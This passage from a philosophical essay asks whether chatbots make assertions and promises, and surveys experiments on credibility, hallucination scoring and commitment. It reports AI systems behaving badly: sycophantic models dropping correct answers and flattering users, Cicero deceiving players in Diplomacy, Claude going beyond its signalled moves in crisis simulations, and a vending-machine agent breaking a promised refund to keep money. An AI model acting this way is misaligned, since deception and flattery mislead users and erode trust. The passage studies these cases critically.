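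Almotahari then uses Dummett's view of truth, on which someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to regulate her assertions so as to get things right for other people. A language model cannot regulate its assertions this way if it is incapable of discursive respect. People can know how to do things they are unable to do, as when a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play the Kreutzer Sonata. But she will play again when her hand heals, whereas a language model would need something it has never had. Almotahari thinks the missing thing is a kind of vulnerability, such as being open to harm from disrespect. He infers that the model does not understand what it is for a sentence to be true, and asks how it could know what the sentence means without that understanding. He presents this as a challenge, not a proof.

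The example of the closed window may show less than Almotahari thinks. The visitor owes the clerk an apology partly because he wasted her effort and slighted her. If a chatbot can't be slighted or have its effort wasted, he would owe it no apology even if it were perfectly disposed to get things right for him. Almotahari could answer that such a disposition is not discursive respect, but he would then have to explain why understanding truth requires discursive respect and not just the disposition.

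His argument also concerns whether the model understands its output. Someone who repeats a Swahili sentence without understanding it still produces a meaningful sentence, so the museum sentence could have a meaning that the chatbot does not understand.

The table applies each theory to "The museum opens at ten on Sunday", a chatbot's answer to a visitor who asked about the local museum.

| Theory | Does the sentence have meaning? | Does it refer to the museum? | Does it need a speaker with stakes? |
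|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning requires the speaker's intentions | No, though readers supply an ersatz meaning | No | No, unless intending requires caring |
| Names keep their reference along chains of use | The theory covers only names and words for kinds | A name for the museum would | No |
| Words denote the dominant causal source of what a system learned | Yes | Yes, if the museum was the main source of the relevant information | No |
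| Meaning is a role in reasoning | Yes, if the model's inferences follow the right patterns | Doubtful, since many things can fit the same pattern | No |
| Producing grammatical words is enough (phatic acts) | Yes | Yes, if the context makes clear which museum | No |
| Words carry their public meaning, and rules of discourse fill in the rest | Yes | Yes, to the one the visitor asked about | No |
| Content comes from a job with a history of success | Yes, if the words inherit their job or training supplied one | Yes, on the same condition | No, but errors must have had costs at some point in the history |
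| Meaningful use requires taking part in norms | The words do, but the chatbot does not use them as a full language user | By the community's norms, yes | For Sambrotta, yes, if the chatbot is to count as a language user |
| Knowing what a sentence means requires understanding truth | The theory leaves this open and doubts that the chatbot knows the meaning | Left open | Not for the words, but the chatbot must be vulnerable to know what they mean |

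## Experiments on how listeners treat speakers and machines that are wrong

According to theories that tie assertion to sanctions, the penalty for saying something false is losing listeners' trust. Psychologists have measured this loss, mostly by asking participants to judge characters in short written stories, called vignettes. In some of the stories the speaker is a robot, and in a few experiments people have dealt with machines that made mistakes in front of them.

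### Confident speakers who are wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that confident witnesses lose more credibility than hesitant ones when they make an error. In their first experiment, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. The witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions was wrong about when a thief left the victim's room. Students found the certain witness more credible than the unsure one unless the witness had made the mistake, in which case they found the certain witness less credible. Only about a dozen students read each version, but a second experiment with 103 participants had a similar result.

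Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, studied how people judge a witness who has an excuse. Participants read two hypothetical witness statements about a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, one confidently and the other with doubts. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 after reading the statements, after learning whether the identification was right, and after learning how good the evidence had been. In one experiment, with 108 people, both witnesses had picked the wrong man, but he was the real passenger's identical twin and also a friend of the driver. In the other, with 109 people, both had picked the right man, but security footage showed that he had his back to them the whole time.

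| What participants knew | Wrong man: confident witness | Wrong man: hesitant witness | Right man: confident witness | Right man: hesitant witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the statements | 4.38 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Whether the identification was right | 2.67 | 4.10 | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| How good the evidence was | 4.07 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 3.94 |

After the error, the confident witness's credibility rating fell by 1.71 points, while the hesitant witness's did not fall. The effect size for the difference between them at that stage was −0.85, where −1 would mean that everyone who rated them differently favoured the hesitant witness. When participants then learned about the twin, the confident witness regained most of his credibility. They seem to have accepted the excuse, as Peirce would have, although they still rated him a little lower than at the start. In an earlier experiment by MacCoun,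 Spellman and Tenney, the confident witness recovered completely.

The confident witness who identified the right man also lost credibility once participants learned that he could not have seen the man's face. A theory on which speakers are accountable only for saying false things would not predict this, because what he said was true. Brandom's scorekeeping fits the result better, since participants could be withdrawing the witness's entitlement to a claim that happened to be correct. But Pozzi and Mazzarella also mention the simpler explanation that a witness who was right by luck may well be wrong next time. People would stop relying on a thermometer for the same reason if they discovered that its sensor had come loose before it showed the correct temperature. Credibility ratings alone don't show whether participants are holding a witness to a norm or only predicting how often he will be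 right.

In *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (2017), Vullioud, Clément and colleagues had participants follow one person's advice because he seemed confident or another's because he seemed competent. When the advice turned out to be bad, the confident adviser lost more trust. The researchers conclude that by speaking confidently, people accept a larger penalty for being wrong in return for being believed. A sceptic could answer that a competent adviser's good record makes one mistake look like an exception, so listeners would again just be predicting how reliable each adviser will be.

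Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, repeated the comparison between confident and hesitant speakers with a question about punishment. Participants imagined that two colleagues, one confident and one hesitant, had misinformed them, and chose which one to give a demeaning project. Of 37 people, 27 chose the confident colleague, and 31 said they would rather ask the hesitant one for advice on another subject. The choice about the project is harder to explain as a prediction of who will be wrong again, because giving someone dull work does not protect you from his next mistake.

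### Asserting and implying

Mazzarella and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a speaker faces milder consequences for a falsehood that he only implies. In one scenario, a projector is missing before a presentation. Adam says that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe says only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. In fact, somebody had misplaced the projector, and Louis had used a different one.

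Of the 41 participants who had understood Joe to mean that the projector was gone, 30 preferred to ask him for advice about kindergartens, as did 35 of 50 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Participants did not reliably punish either man more than the other. In the original experiment, 26 of the 41 gave Adam the bad project, and in the repetition the 50 split evenly. A speaker who took the falsehood for granted, by saying "It was Louis who removed the projector", did no better than one who stated it outright.

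These figures show how many people preferred Joe, not how far their trust in either man fell. Participants may also have preferred Joe simply because the sentence he said was true, regardless of how committed he was to what he implied.

Promises may work differently. *Commitment and communication* reports three studies in which people held speakers to what they meant by a promise, not just what they said. How far they did so depended strongly on how much both sides knew the implied message mattered to the hearer. Hall and Mazzarella (2023) mention a suggestion that could reconcile these results. A speaker may be just as committed to what she implies as to what she says, but her audience can keep track of the commitment more easily when she states it explicitly.

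Speakers are also penalised less when they can deny what they conveyed. In five experiments reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants assessed potential collaborators or advisers who then performed badly. They judged people who had put their confidence into words less favourably than cautious people. They still judged people who had shown confidence only through their manner more favourably than cautious people, unless that manner was clearly tied to a claim that could be checked. A chatbot that types "The museum definitely opens at ten" has put its confidence into words, so if listeners treated it like a person, they would penalise it heavily for being wrong.

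In the vignette experiments, the penalties fall on fictional characters, who lose nothing, though participants presumably imagine people who would mind. Their answers are evidence that listeners keep track of speakers' credibility, as Butlin and Viebahn require, but cannot show whether a speaker must mind losing credibility to make an assertion.

### Robots that lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people apply the idea of lying to machines. He gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. In half of the versions she is in her office, and in the other half she has gone out without his knowing.

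When Ken's statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said the human had lied and 64 per cent said the robot had, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human on a seven-point scale. The clearest difference was in whether they thought Ken intended to deceive when his statement happened to be true. Kneer's regression coefficients imply that about 97 per cent thought the human did and 78 per cent thought the robot did.

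In the story, Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" she is in her office, so participants did not have to decide whether a robot can know or think. The result therefore suggests that people would call a robot a liar if it said something it believed to be false, but it doesn't show whether they think any actual chatbot has beliefs. It is some evidence against the view that only a speaker with interests can assert, since the story doesn't mention anything the robot could lose. A defender of that view could reply that participants who read about a robot called Ken with its own thoughts probably imagine that it has a person's other traits, including interests.

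The participants could blame only Ken, because the questionnaire did not ask about the hotel or the robot's manufacturer. In other experiments, Kneer reports, he and Michael Stuart found that people blame human users less when a robot is involved. He also notes that people do not always judge robots and humans alike. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues found that people judged sacrificing one person to save four to be more wrong when a human did it than when a robot did.

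People may object more to a machine's hidden actions than to its false statements. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* summarises a study in which Andres Rosero and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three hypothetical stories. In one, a robot carer tells a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband will be home soon. In another, a cleaning robot secretly films the house, and in the third, a shop robot complains of pain. Participants found the filming the most deceptive and approved of it least, although that robot had made no statement. They also tended to blame the developers or owners.

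### Machines that make mistakes

People can lose trust in a machine without treating it as a speaker. In a 2015 study, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet real money on forecasts made by a statistical model or a human. Those who had watched the model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. Few people would say the model had asserted its forecasts, so a large loss of trust after an error isn't evidence that people think the machine gave its word.

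Listeners respond to a machine's hedges much as they do to a person's. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and, in most conditions, answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that people treat the text as coming from a speaker, but they could also have learned that first-person hedges are a better warning.

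In 2023, Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy studied responsibility for advice, again with hypothetical stories. A driver used an AI assistant that spoke, an AI assistant that vibrated the steering wheel, or an ordinary navigation aid without AI. Participants insisted that the AI assistants were only tools, yet assigned them part of the responsibility for what happened. They held the vibrating assistant as responsible as the speaking one, so they can't have been assigning responsibility because the voice asserted something.

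Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi reported in 2021 that consumers reacted less harshly to a brand when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had, apparently because they thought the algorithm had less of a mind and was therefore less responsible. They reacted more harshly to the brand when the algorithm was made to seem more human. So people who blame a machine more do not necessarily blame its owner less, although Kneer and Stuart's results would suggest that they do. Customers may be angrier with a company over its chatbot's errors if the chatbot has a name and a friendly manner.

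Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner (2015) tested whether a robot could win back trust by apologising or promising to do better. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, a robot guided people badly and later offered to guide them out of an emergency. An apology or a promise worked if the robot made it when asking people to follow it again, but not if it made it straight after the mistake. If people had taken the apology as making up for a wrong, it would probably have worked straight after the mistake too. It seems to have worked more as a reason to follow the robot this time, though participants may have forgotten the earlier apology by the time they had to choose.

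Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had 240 people work with a robot that made several errors and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After three errors, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. People presumably gave little weight to a promise the robot had already broken, as with Scanlon's profligate friend. But this may not show that they treated the robot as having made a commitment, since people would also stop believing a printer's message that a fault had cleared if the paper kept jamming.

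### Feeling committed to a robot

Another group of experiments measures people's commitment to robots. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, argue that a sense of commitment makes people more willing to contribute to a partner's goals and to rely on the partner's contribution. Powell and Michael, in *Feeling committed to a robot*, add that people who feel committed may be more patient with a robot that is not working smoothly, which is a practical reason to study commitment.

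In *The perception of a robot partner's effort elicits a sense of commitment* (Szekely, Powell and colleagues, 2019), people played a version of the computer game Snake that grew more boring as each round went on. They were told that their partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet, and they could end the round at any time. They played for longer when they saw what they took to be signs of effort from the robot. In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment* (Vignolo, Powell and colleagues, 2022), people teaching a task to a robot called iCub put more effort into their demonstrations when it adapted to them, but only if they had first met the robot when it did not adapt.

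These experiments have an advantage over vignettes because they measure behaviour directly, but they measure the person's commitment to the robot. A player who keeps going because his robot partner seems to be trying hard may feel that he owes it something without thinking that it owes him anything. An experiment on robots' promises would have to test whether people think they have a right to what the robot promised, and whether they think only they can release it from the promise.

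### How far ordinary usage settles the matter

People who say that a robot lied appear to imply that it made an assertion. One could argue that this partly settles whether robots can assert things, because "lie" and "assert" get their meanings from how people use them. Kneer makes the related claim that ordinary people's theory of mind, rather than philosophers' more demanding accounts, determines "how we view, judge, and interact with robots".

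Whether an utterance counts as an assertion may depend on whether listeners feel free to rely on it and to complain if it is false, just as a banknote is money because people accept it as payment. Butlin and Viebahn also cannot simply dismiss ordinary judgements, because their thermometer example relies on an intuition, and if that intuition is evidence, so are the answers of Kneer's participants.

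But people's judgements about machines are too inconsistent to settle much. Kneer cites work in which people treated robots as having minds in indirect tests but were unwilling to say so outright. In other experiments, most people who said that an AI system "knew" something chose not to put the word in scare quotes when given the option, while people who called an AI system's painting art denied that the system had wanted to make a painting. Longin's participants called the driving assistants tools but also held them partly responsible.

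Even if every listener applied the norms of assertion to a chatbot, that would not settle whether the chatbot is bound by what it says. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, tried a sow for killing a child and sentenced her to death. The court treated the sow as answerable, but she could not grasp a duty and so had not broken one. Brandom requires a speaker to keep score and Marsili requires a speaker to undertake the commitment, and listeners cannot do either for the speaker. Applying the norms to a chatbot therefore removes one obstacle to its being bound, but what the chatbot itself can do still matters.

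A better experiment would separate complaining about a source from predicting its accuracy. Suppose the visitor who found the museum shut learns that the source of the wrong opening time has been corrected and is now very reliable. If the source was a stopped clock, he can start using it again and has no remaining complaint. If it was a clerk who gave the time without checking, he may trust her from now on and still think she owes him an apology. Researchers could put people through the same experience with a working chatbot and ask what, if anything, it still owes them. If people answered as they would about the clerk, the appeal to ordinary usage would no longer depend on a story in which the robot is simply stipulated to have beliefs.

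## Experiments on whether language models behave like committed speakers

A museum clerk who would lose her job for giving a wrong opening time is likely to check the timetable or admit that she doesn't know. If a caller doubts her, she can explain where she got the time, and if she promises to ring back, she usually does. Researchers have tested whether language models behave similarly. They have told models that they will lose points for wrong answers, challenged their correct answers, compared their announced moves with their actual ones, offered them tips, and threatened them. Some have built small networks whose own functioning worsens when they make mistakes.

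### Penalties for wrong answers

Developers usually score language models on tests that take no points off for wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked each answer right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a chatbot guesses that a museum opens at ten on Sunday, and has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right scores better on average.

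*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*), a later version of the argument, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) puts more of the blame on human raters, who reward answers for seeming sincere.

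Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The chatbot's guess about the museum would then earn 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should abstain. An answer with a 90 per cent chance of being right would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and it should give that one.

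Unlike a penalty applied during training, a penalty stated in the prompt doesn't change a model's weights. In 2026 Kalai and colleagues stated such penalties to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable models available. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that all four abstained more often as the confidence threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored worse than it would have by never answering.

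Other tests found a weaker response. The models in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) kept answering difficult questions as the stated penalty grew, so their average scores fell below zero. Telling them to use their confidence to avoid the penalty made almost no difference. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they could lose as much as 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 99 per cent sure, but Moon reports that the models adjusted only partly.

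The wording of the instruction can matter more than the size of the penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated threshold. With a prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5 per cent of questions until the threshold reached 80 per cent. With the threshold at 100 per cent, 13 of 20 other prompts produced abstention rates above 80 per cent.

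Moon's own experiments show that a high abstention rate can be misleading, because models may abstain often without abstaining more when the penalty for errors rises. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models on trivia questions and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. At *t* = 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9, which is equivalent to raising the penalty from 1 to 9, lowered the abstention rate by almost a percentage point.

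Some of the models also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one. A speaker who followed the rule and had a settled view of how likely her answer was to be right would never do this. One model made this or a similar reversal on 40 per cent of the questions. Moon then told the models the probability that a given answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, and the threshold still made little difference. The models had 3 to 8 billion weights, and the *Nature* results suggest that larger models respond more to the threshold.

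Training with penalties can work better, but an early attempt failed for a technical reason that He, He and colleagues (2026) identify in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. The training method samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Suppose four of eight answers are right. At *t* = 0.5 the right ones earn 1 and the wrong ones −1, so the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. At *t* = 0.9 the rewards are 1 and −9, so the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5. The method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1 and −1 in both cases. The weights therefore receive the same correction, even though the penalty described in the prompt is nine times as large at *t* = 0.9.

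He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, because very large penalties made training unstable. They then trained a model with 4 billion weights and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. It did much worse on the obscure facts in a checked version of SimpleQA, where its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the requested level.

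Moon tried training without penalties and got a more fragile result. Moon trained a version of OLMo 3, an open model, to imitate examples that answered a question only if the model's estimated chance of being right was above the stated threshold. The examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.75, the trained model answered only 1 per cent of questions, but it answered more than 90 per cent when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". A person who had learned when to admit ignorance would presumably not start guessing again because they were asked for a short answer.

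Even successful training with penalties does not show that the penalties are bad for the model. The table compares four ways of scoring the guess about the museum, with *t* = 0.75 in the last three rows.

| Scoring | Right answer | Abstaining | Wrong answer | Average for a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
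| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | Abstain |
| Smaller rewards and penalties | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.15 | Abstain |

The last three rules all favour the same behaviour at any given level of confidence, even though one deducts 3 points for a wrong answer and another never deducts points. So if a model learns to abstain at the right times, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether the developers penalised guessing or rewarded restraint, let alone whether either was good or bad for the model. People also respond similarly to fines and bonuses, but we have other reasons to think that losing money is bad for them.

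The failures are also poor evidence that nothing matters to a model. The points in a prompt can't be exchanged for anything, and a person playing a quiz without a prize may guess too. A simpler explanation is that the model can't tell how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses the scoring rule in the table's last row, notes that the rule gives a model an incentive but not knowledge of its own accuracy.

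### Defending and withdrawing claims

On Marsili's account, a speaker must defend a claim against a fair challenge and withdraw it if the defence fails. A model can therefore fail by giving up a correct answer too easily or by refusing to withdraw a false one.

Early chatbots easily gave up correct answers when challenged. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked chatbots factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions. Later that year, Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven classification tasks. The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent on average. "Are you sure?" adds no information about the question, so a model that drops a correct answer in response does so for some reason other than a failed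 defence.

In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then contradicted their answers. The models changed their answers in 58.2 per cent of cases, moving to a correct answer in 43.5 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent. Many of the changes were therefore ones a responsible speaker should have made. But a model that agreed with every objection would also be right whenever the objection was, so these figures do not show that the models weighed what the user said.

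In another 2025 study, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues had models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, answer a question, read advice from another model and then answer again. The researchers sometimes hid a model's first answer before it answered again, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said. Models changed their minds less often, and were more confident in their first answer, when they could see it. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them.

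The researchers describe the first effect as a drive for consistency with "prior commitments". It resembles standing by one's word, because the model keeps an answer because it has already given it. But a clerk who repeats that the museum opens at ten only because she has already said so is being stubborn. To defend the claim, she has to say how she knows it.

Users' reactions can make a chatbot behave less like a committed speaker. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the model flattered users and endorsed whatever they said. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened other training signals that had limited such behaviour. Because these ratings came from people who were actually talking to the chatbot, they are closer than hired raters' scores to the sanctions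 that Butlin and Viebahn have in mind, yet they helped to make the model less willing to disagree with users.

People also give way under pressure. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. We still take people to be asserting something when they compare lines. A speaker has to make a claim before she can take it back, even if she takes it back too readily.

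Claude 1.3's record is harder to excuse. If a speaker withdraws any claim as soon as someone questions it, hearers gain little from being able to hold the speaker to it. On Brandom's account, a speaker must be able to tell which objections count against a claim, and a model that accepts every objection does not show that ability. Models that sometimes resist a bad objection and sometimes accept a good one show more of this ability, though not always reliably.

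### "But I don't believe that"

A chatbot may tell a visitor that the museum opens at ten and, when asked about its inner life, reply that it has no beliefs. Together, the two statements come close to a kind of sentence that G. E. Moore discussed in 1942. A standard example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it can rain without a person believing it. The sentence still seems absurd, and the usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is reading the sentence aloud from a worksheet, because she isn't asserting it.

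In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues gave 12 language models sentences spoken by an imaginary woman and asked whether what she said made sense. Eleven were open models from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the twelfth was Claude Haiku 5.5. In some sentences the woman stated something and then denied believing it, as in "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than contradictions such as "The side gate is closed, but it isn't." People rank the three kinds of sentences in the same order.

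The models' judgements also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher asks her to read a line from her worksheet and add a comment. She reads that the side gate is closed and adds that she doesn't believe it. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, this context raised acceptance of the sentence by 53 percentage points on average, compared with only 6 for an ordinary sentence. In another control, Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is not on the worksheet, and acceptance fell by 4 points. So most of the models were responding to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out.

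Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models reached these judgements. They described situations and asked how likely Robin was to say various things in each. In one situation, she has seen that a glass walkway passed its inspection, but she can't shake the feeling that it will break. Most of the models rated her as likely to say that the walkway is not safe, and ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that." The researchers also asked what situation Robin might be in if she did say that sentence. Many of the same models included the walkway situation, even though they had ruled out her saying the sentence in it. Such mismatches became more common when the models wrote out their reasoning.

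In that written reasoning, the models often cited a rule. When they had no context for the sentence, they rejected it in 70 per cent of their reasoning texts by naming Moore's paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. Haiku cited such a rule every time it considered the walkway, and based its judgement on the rule about half the time, even though the context arguably makes the sentence acceptable. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

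That conclusion fits the mismatches, but a person can also know a rule and apply it inconsistently. The researchers warn that written reasoning may not reveal how a model reached its answer. The results are evidence that models can keep track of what assertion requires of other people, which is part of what Brandom calls keeping score. Because the questions were all about Robin, the results do not show whether a model meets those requirements when it answers a visitor.

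A more direct test would use the chatbot that gives a museum's opening time and then denies having beliefs. The denial may only reflect the chatbot's training. But if the denial is true and proper assertion requires sincerity, the chatbot's claim about the museum was improper. It could still be an assertion, since a lie is an improper assertion too. The two statements clash only if the chatbot put the first forward as true, so a user's finding the combination odd suggests that he heard the opening time as an assertion.

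### Announcing a move and making it

Games let researchers compare what a player announces with what it then does. An early case was Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then write down their moves in secret. Its developers trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. But Peter Park and colleagues found a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Human players are not much more honest than Cicero. After running two dozen games between people and Cicero, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero won through tactics and was limited at deception and persuasion.

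Announcements are more useful when players want the same thing. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if all the players hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it without the others gets nothing. In 2025, Hachem Madmoun and Salem Lahlou had four language-model agents play this game. The agents never cooperated without messages, but cooperated 48.3 per cent of the time when each could send a single word before moving. The theory of cheap talk predicts this improvement, since a player who has announced that it will hunt the stag gains nothing by deserting if it expects the others to hunt too.

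In experiments published in 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, a model publicly signalled what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Rivals could remember earlier turns, so a model that misled them risked its reputation. Payne found that Claude's actions nearly always matched its signals when little was at stake. As the crises became more serious, it repeatedly went further than it had said it would. Playing repeated turns seems to have given Claude a reason to build trust early, but that trust also made its later signals more misleading.

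A simulation by the company Andon Labs in February 2026 involved something closer to an ordinary promise. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. When a customer complained about an item that was past its date, the model promised her a refund, then decided not to pay because every dollar counted. Nobody in the simulation punished the model for this, so keeping the money served the goal in its instructions.

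These cases don't yield a general rate at which language models keep promises, because each result depends on the particular game and its instructions. A model told to win at Diplomacy will probably lie more than one that sets reminders. It would help to vary the gain from breaking a promise separately from the penalty. A model that kept its word only as long as the expected penalty exceeded the gain would resemble the art dealer who calculates what she can get away with, while one that kept its word whatever the gain would resemble the dealer who never sells a painting she has promised to hold.

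Neither pattern would show that the model had taken on an obligation. A 2008 experiment by Christoph Vanberg suggests a better test. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and then one of them chose whether to share money or keep more for himself. Vanberg sometimes switched partners before the choice and told the person choosing what someone else had said to his new partner. People who had promised to share did so about three quarters of the time if they kept the same partner, but about half the time if they had a new partner to whom someone else had made a promise. This suggests that people cared about keeping their own word, and not only about disappointing someone who expected money.

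An experimenter could swap two running copies of a language model in the same way. If a copy honoured its own promises more often than the other copy's, it would be treating them as its own. If it honoured both equally often, it might be responding only to what the partner expects, or it might count both copies as the same promisor, a possibility that doesn't arise for Vanberg's participants.

People can make a promise and then break it, as about a quarter of the people in Vanberg's experiment did to a partner they still had. Andon Labs' customer could complain that the model broke its word only if it had given its word. The model's failure to do what it said therefore doesn't settle whether it promised, and calling that failure a betrayal assumes that it did.

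### Tips, threats and stipulated pain

Users sometimes try to give a chatbot something to lose by writing a threat into the prompt. In May 2025, Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that models tend to do better if you threaten them, even with physical violence. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues tested the idea that year. They gave five models difficult multiple-choice questions and asked each question 25 times. In some prompts they promised a tip of a thousand dollars, or a trillion, and in others they threatened to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to human resources.

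Tips and threats rarely made a significant difference to a model's overall score. Some prompts changed the results on individual questions by more than 30 percentage points, but the changes went in both directions and followed no pattern that a user could predict.

The null result doesn't show that the models had no interests, because nobody was going to pay the tip or throw the punch, and a person who knows that a threat is empty may ignore it too. A positive result wouldn't have shown that they had interests either. People in human writing often try harder when threatened, so a model trained on that writing might produce more careful text after a threat even if it had nothing at stake.

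Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues used a subtler test in 2024. They told models to win as many points as possible in a simple game, but added that the option with the most points would also bring pain of a stated intensity. In other versions, an option with fewer points brought pleasure. The idea comes partly from animal experiments. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel had given hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, and found that the crabs were less likely to leave the kind of shell they preferred. A reflex would presumably not depend on the quality of the shell, so the crabs seemed to be weighing the shock against losing a good shell.

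Some models also made trade-offs. In at least one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each chose the option with the most points while the stated pain or pleasure was mild, and mostly switched to another option once its intensity passed a certain level. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity.

Unlike the crab, which received a shock, the model read a sentence about pain. Keeling and colleagues did not claim that the models felt pain. The models would make the same choices if they were only predicting what someone in that position would do, just as a novelist can work out how much pain a character would accept for a given reward without feeling any of it.

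In 2026, Francesca Bianco and Derek Shiller examined the internal states of a small model, Gemma 2 9B, as it made a similar choice. They found that the states distinguished pain from pleasure as early as the first stages of processing, and that shifting them along the relevant direction at late stages changed how strongly the model favoured one option. So the stated pain was a cause of the choice. But any word that affects a model's decision must do so through its internal states, including the word "umbrella" in a question about what to pack. The finding explains how the model made the trade-off, but showing that pain was bad for the model would take a further argument.

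### Networks with needs of their own

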